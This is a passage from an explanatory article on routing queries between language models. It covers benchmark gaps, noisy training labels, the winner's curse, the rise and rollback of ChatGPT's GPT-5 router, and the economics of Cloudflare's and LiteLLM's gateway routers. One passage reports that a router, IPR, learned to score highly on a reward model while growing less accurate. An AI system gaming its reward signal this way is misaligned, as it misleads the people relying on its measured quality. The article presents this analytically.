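| Activations | 76.1 | 75.3 | 83.4 |
| Perfect choice | 89.3 | 92.0 | 89.4 |

With the strong models, the activation router closed about 45% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice of model for each query. It closed only about 20% with the small models and 17% with the mixed group. In the mixed group, all nine models were right on 52.5% of the queries and all were wrong on 12.8%, so the choice of model mattered for only about a third. Of the five text-based routers that Varshney and colleagues tested on this group, only one beat the best single model.

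Amazon researchers had similar results with 11 recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. In *Scalable Prompt Routing via Fine-Grained Latent Task Discovery*, Zhang, Adeshina and colleagues (2026) found that Sonnet alone averaged 79.6% on ten benchmarks. Six earlier routers averaged between 62.9% and 76.3%, and their own router, FineRouter, averaged 79.9%. Judging by the percentages, one of the benchmarks had only 19 problems. One more right answer there would raise the average by 0.5 points, which is more than FineRouter's 0.3-point lead over Sonnet.

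The case for routing is stronger when the aim is to save money. On a sample from LLMRouterBench, always using the largest model gave 57.2% accuracy, while Tang and colleagues' router gave 56.2% for about a quarter of the cost. Another router, RouterDC, had exactly the same accuracy and cost as the largest model, so it evidently sent every query to that model.

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set up a public leaderboard to make such comparisons easier. Its questions cover many subjects at several levels of difficulty, and it ranks routers on cost as well as accuracy. R2-Router was in first place when a conference accepted its paper in 2026.

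### What the training labels measure

A router can only learn to predict the labels in its training data. For the 12 routers that Li lists, these labels include right-or-wrong marks, reward model scores, preference votes and automatic comparisons of texts.

Right-or-wrong marks produce many ties when the models are good. If eight models answer a query correctly, a developer training a router to name the best one must still label one of them as best. Zhang and colleagues warn that the label then tends to go to whichever model comes first in the list, and the router learns to pick that model every time. They used a Skywork reward model's scores instead, which rarely tie.

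But reward scores and accuracy can disagree. The table compares the average reward with accuracy on the ten benchmarks.

| Method | Reward score | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 0.621 | 79.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.620 | 73.6 |
| IPR, the method of Feng and colleagues | 0.646 | 76.3 |
| FineRouter | 0.652 | 79.9 |

IPR got a higher reward score than Sonnet but was less accurate on seven of the ten benchmarks, because it had learned what the reward model scores highly. Pombal and colleagues found the same kind of metric interference in translation. Feng and colleagues report that their router cut costs by 43.9% while matching the quality of the strongest Claude model in their test. That result is open to the same interference, because an earlier Skywork reward model supplied both the training labels and the measure of quality.

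Most training sets also contain only one answer per model to each query, and another attempt might have gone differently. Suppose model A gets a query right 60% of the time and model B 50% of the time. If their results are independent and each model makes one attempt, they tie half the time, only A is right 30% of the time, and only B, the worse model, is right 20% of the time.

In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers per query from each of six models, five to each of five rewordings. The best model changed between samples on 97% of the queries from GPQA, a hard science test, and on 64.5% of those from a set of maths problems. A single change among many samples may be enough to count, so these figures sound worse than they are. Even so, on a reading test, the label from one sample differed from the label based on all 25 in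 47% of cases.

Lai and colleagues then trained seven kinds of router on labels that averaged the repeated answers and subtracted a penalty for inconsistent quality. This improved 40 of 42 results, usually by a few hundredths on a score that combines quality and cost. Nine answers per query worked nearly as well as 25. A developer could instead spend the same money on single answers to more queries, since a router that averages over many similar queries evens out some of the chance variation in answer quality.

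### What users prefer

Even a perfect answer key cannot show which of two good answers a user would prefer. *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) presents a website that tests routers on users' preferences. The user enters a query and a budget, and 19 routers each recommend a model. The two most recommended models answer the query. Without knowing which model wrote which answer, the user picks the better one, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. Each router that recommended one of the two models is given that model's result.

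By 8 June 2026 the site had collected 109 votes. The matrix factorisation version of RouteLLM came first, although it had done badly in Zhang and colleagues' test. A close relative of a router called MIRT came second. MIRT itself came last, although Xue and colleagues report that it had led RouterArena before their own router did. These results could mean that benchmarks predict users' preferences poorly, but there are too few votes to tell. A router in 25 comparisons would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on its win rate.

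The design also favours conventional choices. If only one router picks a model, users will probably never see that model's answer, so the router gets no credit even if the answer is good.

Tang and colleagues tested routers on a larger set of votes, with 2,678 queries and 105 models. Each router had to predict which of two models a person had preferred. Five earlier routers were right 48% to 53% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing on a test of about 536 votes. Their own router was right 58% to 60% of the time. The test was hard because each model appeared in only about 40 training comparisons.

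### The highest of many noisy predictions

The perfect choice in these benchmarks is partly luck as well. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) defines the best that any router could achieve as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_m \mu_{nm}$$

where $\mu_{nm}$ is model $m$'s average quality on query $n$ over many attempts. Benchmarks usually record one attempt. If ten models each had an independent 50% chance of being right on every query, no router could get more than 50%. But at least one of the ten recorded answers would be right 99.9% of the time, so the benchmark would put a perfect choice at 99.9%. Real models are more consistent than this, but the gaps in the tables above are probably somewhat too large, and routers may be closer to the true limit than they seem.

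A router's predictions have a similar problem, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) draws on this idea in analyzing the limits of routing. Suppose every model has a true quality of 0.80 on a query, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The router picks the model with the highest prediction, and that prediction is usually above 0.80.

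| Number of models | Average of the highest prediction | True quality |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

If the models really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that repeatedly keep the best-scoring change to themselves, and it applies to routers too. If the errors average out to zero, the highest estimate is too high by

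$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

on average. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimates, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average highest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten models and 2.04 for 30. With $\sigma = 0.07$ and $h^2 = 0.5$, the winner of ten leads the average prediction by about 0.11, and half of that lead is luck.

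If the predictions for all models are equally noisy, the model with the highest prediction is still the best bet, even when that prediction is inflated. The choice suffers when some predictions are noisier than others, as with a new model that has few recorded answers. Suppose a router correctly predicts a quality of 0.80 for an established model, while a new model's true quality is 0.75 and its predictions have an error of 0.10. The new model then gets the higher prediction on 31% of queries. With five such new models and independent errors, one of them gets the highest prediction on 84% of queries, and average quality falls from 0.80 to about 0.76. This is consistent with LLMRouterBench's finding that much larger pools of models bring little gain.

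R2-Router compares 240 combinations of model and length for each query. Xue and colleagues prove that adding length settings can never lower the best achievable score. The proof applies only to true quality, but their quality predictions were evidently accurate enough for the extra options to help.

One way to reduce the problem is to combine each prediction with a more stable average. FineRouter sorts queries into 332 types of task and averages its prediction for each query with the model's typical score on that type. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the individual predictions alone gave 77.0% accuracy and the combination gave 79.9%. Picking one model for each type of task, without individual predictions, gave 79.7%.

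## Automatic model choice in products: ChatGPT and Cloudflare

A company that runs a chatbot has far more queries than any benchmark, but hardly any of them come with a graded answer. OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT in August 2025 and trained it partly on users' behavior. By September 2026, OpenAI had removed most automatic switching for individual users. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, launched a router for software developers that month.

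### The GPT-5 router

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The idea is older than GPT-5; William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that developers had used ensembles of models since around 2018.

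In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the router would help people who had never opened the model menu, because they would now get the reasoning model when a question justified it. But he called the router "okay but not great" and found some randomness in its choices.

The router was down for many hours on the day GPT-5 launched. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this may have made GPT-5 seem less capable, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering (9to5Mac, 2025). Without that information, users could not tell whether a poor answer came from a weak model or from the router choosing the wrong model.

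The AI news site The Decoder reported that some users also suspected OpenAI of using the router to send expensive requests to cheaper models. Paying customers at first lost much of their allowance for reasoning. OpenAI then raised it to 3,000 messages a week and brought back GPT-4o for them. On 12 August, five days after the launch, it let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking".

For free users, the router seems to have raised costs. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router increased their use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. If a reasoning answer costs 20 times as much as a fast one, raising their share from 1% to 7% almost doubles the average cost, from 1.19 to 2.33 times the price of a fast answer. The suspicion is more plausible for paying users, many of whom had been choosing reasoning models themselves.

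### What user behaviour shows about quality

OpenAI listed three signals that it used to keep training the router: when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness.

A user who gets a poor answer from the fast model and then switches to the reasoning model is probably dissatisfied. But a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch. If $e$ is the share of answers that are bad and $d$ is the chance that a user notices a bad one, the share of answers followed by a switch is about

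$$e \times d$$

A router trained on switches can't separate the two factors. Suppose the fast model writes emails and answers tax questions.

| | Emails | Tax questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad answers per 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Share of bad answers that users notice | 80% | 10% |
| Switches per 100 | 8 | 3 |

The router would learn to send emails to the reasoning model and tax questions to the fast model, even though the fast model is wrong three times as often on tax. This problem gets worse as the wrong answers become more convincing.

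Users also switch for other reasons. For example, they may change from the reasoning model to the fast one because they are tired of waiting. People who never open the menu don't switch even when their answers are bad, so the signal comes mostly from experienced users.

Preference rates include people who would not bother to switch. The rates are useful for assessing tone, clarity and whether a letter sounds right, which users can judge themselves. They are less useful for facts that users would have to look up, and they can be biased toward longer answers, as the AlpacaEval results showed. Like the Chatbot Arena votes used to train RouteLLM, they record which answer people preferred but not how much the difference mattered.

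Measured correctness can reveal the tax errors that users miss, but only for questions with an answer key or some other check. These questions may also differ from what people usually ask, so a router could learn to recognise which exam questions need reasoning and still misjudge ordinary requests.

### Why OpenAI withdrew it

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan to reasoning. These users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* give maximising choice as the reason. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* gives another reason, that the router had reduced daily active users because people preferred speed to better answers.

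Both reasons could be true, but OpenAI's later changes fit the second one well. In January 2026, it shortened the default reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. In February, it shortened it slightly again after further tests. These changes affected people who had chosen a reasoning model, so the preference for speed was not limited to free users.

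Daily use was not among the three training signals that OpenAI had listed. It depends on both answer quality and waiting time, so a router can lose users even if it always chooses the more accurate model. In *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. That may be too much to expect of people with simple requests, such as a recipe, but the drop in use doesn't show that the fast answers were just as good.

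Paying users kept the router for longer. The Decoder reported that by the time GPT-5.4 was the latest model, OpenAI had moved the automatic option into a "Configure" menu. OpenAI made it an on-off setting in June 2026 and retired it for the Plus and Pro plans on 14 September, except for model switches made for safety.

### What ChatGPT does now

As of December 2026, most people choose for themselves how much ChatGPT reasons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers can choose Instant, Medium or High, and Pro subscribers can also choose higher levels. Free and Go users can select "Think" for harder questions.

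Some automatic choices remain. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can still add reasoning on the Business plan when the user has selected Instant, which may use part of the user's reasoning allowance. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, this no longer happens unless the organisation has set up specialised medical routing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. When users reach a reasoning limit, ChatGPT may continue with another model because of their allowance rather than the query.

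When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. GPT-6 Sol now powers every level from Instant to Extra High, so a user who selects GPT-6 is mostly choosing how long one model reasons. The models may also do some of the routing themselves, since GPT-5.1 Instant could already reason briefly about harder questions in November 2025.

A routing rule can quickly become outdated, as happened with the safety switches. In 2025, the router at first sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. That October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and began sending them to the faster model.

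### Cloudflare's Auto Router

ChatGPT users wait for answers, but OpenAI pays for the computing. Developers who build applications on other companies' models pay for every call, so they have more reason than ChatGPT users to want a router that saves money. Many developers send these calls through a gateway, a service that connects an application to models from several companies. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026), published on 30 September, announced a router for its gateway. A classifier running on Cloudflare's network assesses each request, and the router weighs the answer's expected quality against the cost of the tokens.

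The classifier scores each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). Complexity and ambiguity affect how likely a cheap model is to get the answer wrong, while stakes are how much harm a wrong answer would do. A request that depends on context, such as "do the same for the other file", may be impossible to judge by itself.

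One way to use a stakes score is to let it set $\lambda$, the price of quality in the usual routing rule. If $\hat{s}$ is the predicted chance that an answer is right, $\hat{c}$ is the predicted cost of the call, and a wrong answer costs $L$, the expected total cost is

$$\hat{c} + (1-\hat{s})L$$

Minimising this is the same as maximising $\hat{s} - \hat{c}/L$, so $\lambda = 1/L$. For the tenant's letter, the choice between the cheap and the strong model changed at $\lambda = 0.08/19$. If we treat quality as the chance of a usable letter, the strong model is worth its price when a bad letter costs more than $19/0.08$, or about 238, which is the price of 12 calls to the strong model. The cost of a bad letter may be below this threshold for a friendly first reminder to the landlord, but is likely to be above it for a letter that the tenant will use in court.

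On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Whether the router does better than random assignment at the same cost depends on the cheaper models. For example, if there were just one cheaper model, costing a tenth as much as Opus, sending a random 26% of tasks to Opus and the rest to the cheaper model would also cost a third as much as always using Opus. If the cheaper model's success rate were 20 points below that of Opus, this random mix would lose about 15 points, so the router would be clearly better. If the gap were only 12 points, the mix would lose about 9 points, slightly less than the router, so the classifier would have added nothing.

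LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* includes this kind of comparison. LiteLLM, which makes gateway software, tested two of its own routers on three Gemini models against a shuffled control that cost the same but did not match models to queries. Both routers cut costs by about 58%. The first, which chose a model by the meaning of the query, got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right and won 46.8% of comparisons with the strongest model, where 50% would mean equal quality. The second, which used fixed rules to score complexity, got 71 right and won 41.5%. Only the first router did significantly better than the shuffled control.

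The failure of a rule-based complexity score shows that a router can save more than half the cost with choices that are no better than chance. This result may not apply to Cloudflare's router, which uses a classifier with four scores.

### Stakes in a long session

InfoQ also reports that practitioners doubt whether a judgment of stakes stays accurate over a long agent session. An agent makes many requests to complete one task, and the reason the task matters may appear only in the first. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that it is working on a live payment system. Forty requests later, the developer writes "yes, go ahead". That message is simple and unambiguous, and a classifier that reads only the latest message cannot detect that the agent's next action could delete customer records.

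Vendors have tried opposite solutions. TrueFoundry, another gateway company, keeps classifying later turns of a conversation but only switches to a stronger model, never a weaker one. If the first message gets a high score, the strong model will also handle a later reply such as "yes, go ahead". The drawback is that one difficult question makes every later turn expensive, even a request to fix a typo.

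LiteLLM used to keep a session on one model, but it now classifies every turn separately by default because it found that staying with one model reduced quality without saving money. Its language-model classifier has a default context window of three. That would help it classify a request like "do the same for the other file", but the window would not include a warning given 40 requests earlier.

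Switching models mid-conversation also has a cost that isn't included in the listed prices. Providers store the text that a model has already processed and charge less for reading it again, which is known as prompt caching. *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours* (Perez, 2026) puts the discount at 75% to 90%. At 90%, the strong model rereads a long conversation for a tenth of its normal price. A model that costs a fifth as much but has no stored copy must read everything at full price. If we count only the cost of reading the old conversation, its first turn is therefore twice as expensive as staying with the strong model. Later turns are cheaper because the new model has its own cache, but the switch saves money overall only from the third turn, so a router that changes models every turn may never recover the extra cost.

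Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) credits the combination of caching and routing with reducing the bill for the company's AI code reviewer by 68% while making reviews faster. The figure covers both methods, so it doesn't measure how much routing alone can save.

### Does routing pay?

Defenders of routing point to its lower cost per query. Companies told Fortune (2026) that routing cuts the cost of running models by double-digit percentages, in some cases up to 30%. Cloudflare's benchmark showed a much larger saving of two-thirds, but it compared routing with using an expensive model for everything. A company that already uses cheap models for simple jobs saves less.

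Critics reply that a cheap answer is not cheap if someone has to ask again or correct it. Eisele (2026), in *What It Takes To Trust Automatic Model Routing*, favours the cost per accepted result, and a market guide, Frontier's *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (2026), also argues that accepted outcomes should govern the economics. The measure is

$$\frac{\text{cost of all calls} + \text{cost of checking and corrections}}{\text{number of accepted results}}$$

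Cloudflare's figures show how much this can matter. Suppose Opus costs $1 per task and succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, while the router costs a third as much and succeeds on 70. A person finds and fixes every failure, so all 100 results are accepted in the end. Leaving out the cost of checking, which is the same for both, gives these costs per accepted result:

| Cost of fixing one failure | Opus | Router |
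|---:|---:|---:|
| $2 | $1.40 | $0.93 |
| $10 | $3.00 | $3.33 |

The two cost the same when fixing a failure costs $6.67. This figure depends only on the ten extra failures and the saving on calls, not on the assumed success rate of 80%. A few minutes of an engineer's time can cost more than that. If a failure only means running Opus afterwards, a fix costs about $1 and the router is cheaper.

LiteLLM tested its router on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line. The router and Claude Opus 5 alone each solved 16 tasks, but the router cost $14.34 and Opus $19.74, or about $0.90 and $1.23 per solved task. One more failure would lower the success rate by almost 5 points, so the test is too small to rule out a moderate loss of quality.

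The company Manifest launched its router in March 2026, deprecated it in June after four months and about 7,000 users, and planned to shut it down on 1 September. The router sorted requests into four levels of complexity. Perez, who wrote Manifest's explanation, says the results were mixed and that complexity often can't be judged from the prompt. A request to improve a software project's tests is easy if the project is a personal website and extremely hard if it is the Linux kernel, and the agent can't tell which it is until it opens the files.

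Perez's other reasons are that caching saves more than routing, that changing models during a session lowers the quality of the work, and that unpredictable behaviour makes a system harder to test and maintain. The post includes no measurements of these effects, and Manifest still sells a gateway, so this is one vendor's account of its decision. Perez also accepts that routing may be useful elsewhere.

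Manifest now recommends choosing a model by hand for each kind of request. Zhang and colleagues' results give this some support, since picking one model for each type of task was almost as accurate as their full router. However, their system sorted the queries into types automatically, and a developer with a mixed stream of requests would still need to sort them.

The cost per accepted result can also mislead because people can accept wrong results. In the example with $10 fixes, suppose the person checking finds only half of the failures and accepts the rest. The cost per accepted result falls to $2.00 for Opus and $1.83 for the router, so the router looks cheaper, even though 15 of its accepted results are wrong, compared with 10 for Opus. Counting errors that turn up later would correct some of this. Until then, errors that people miss don't raise the measured cost, just as they don't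 prompt users to switch models.
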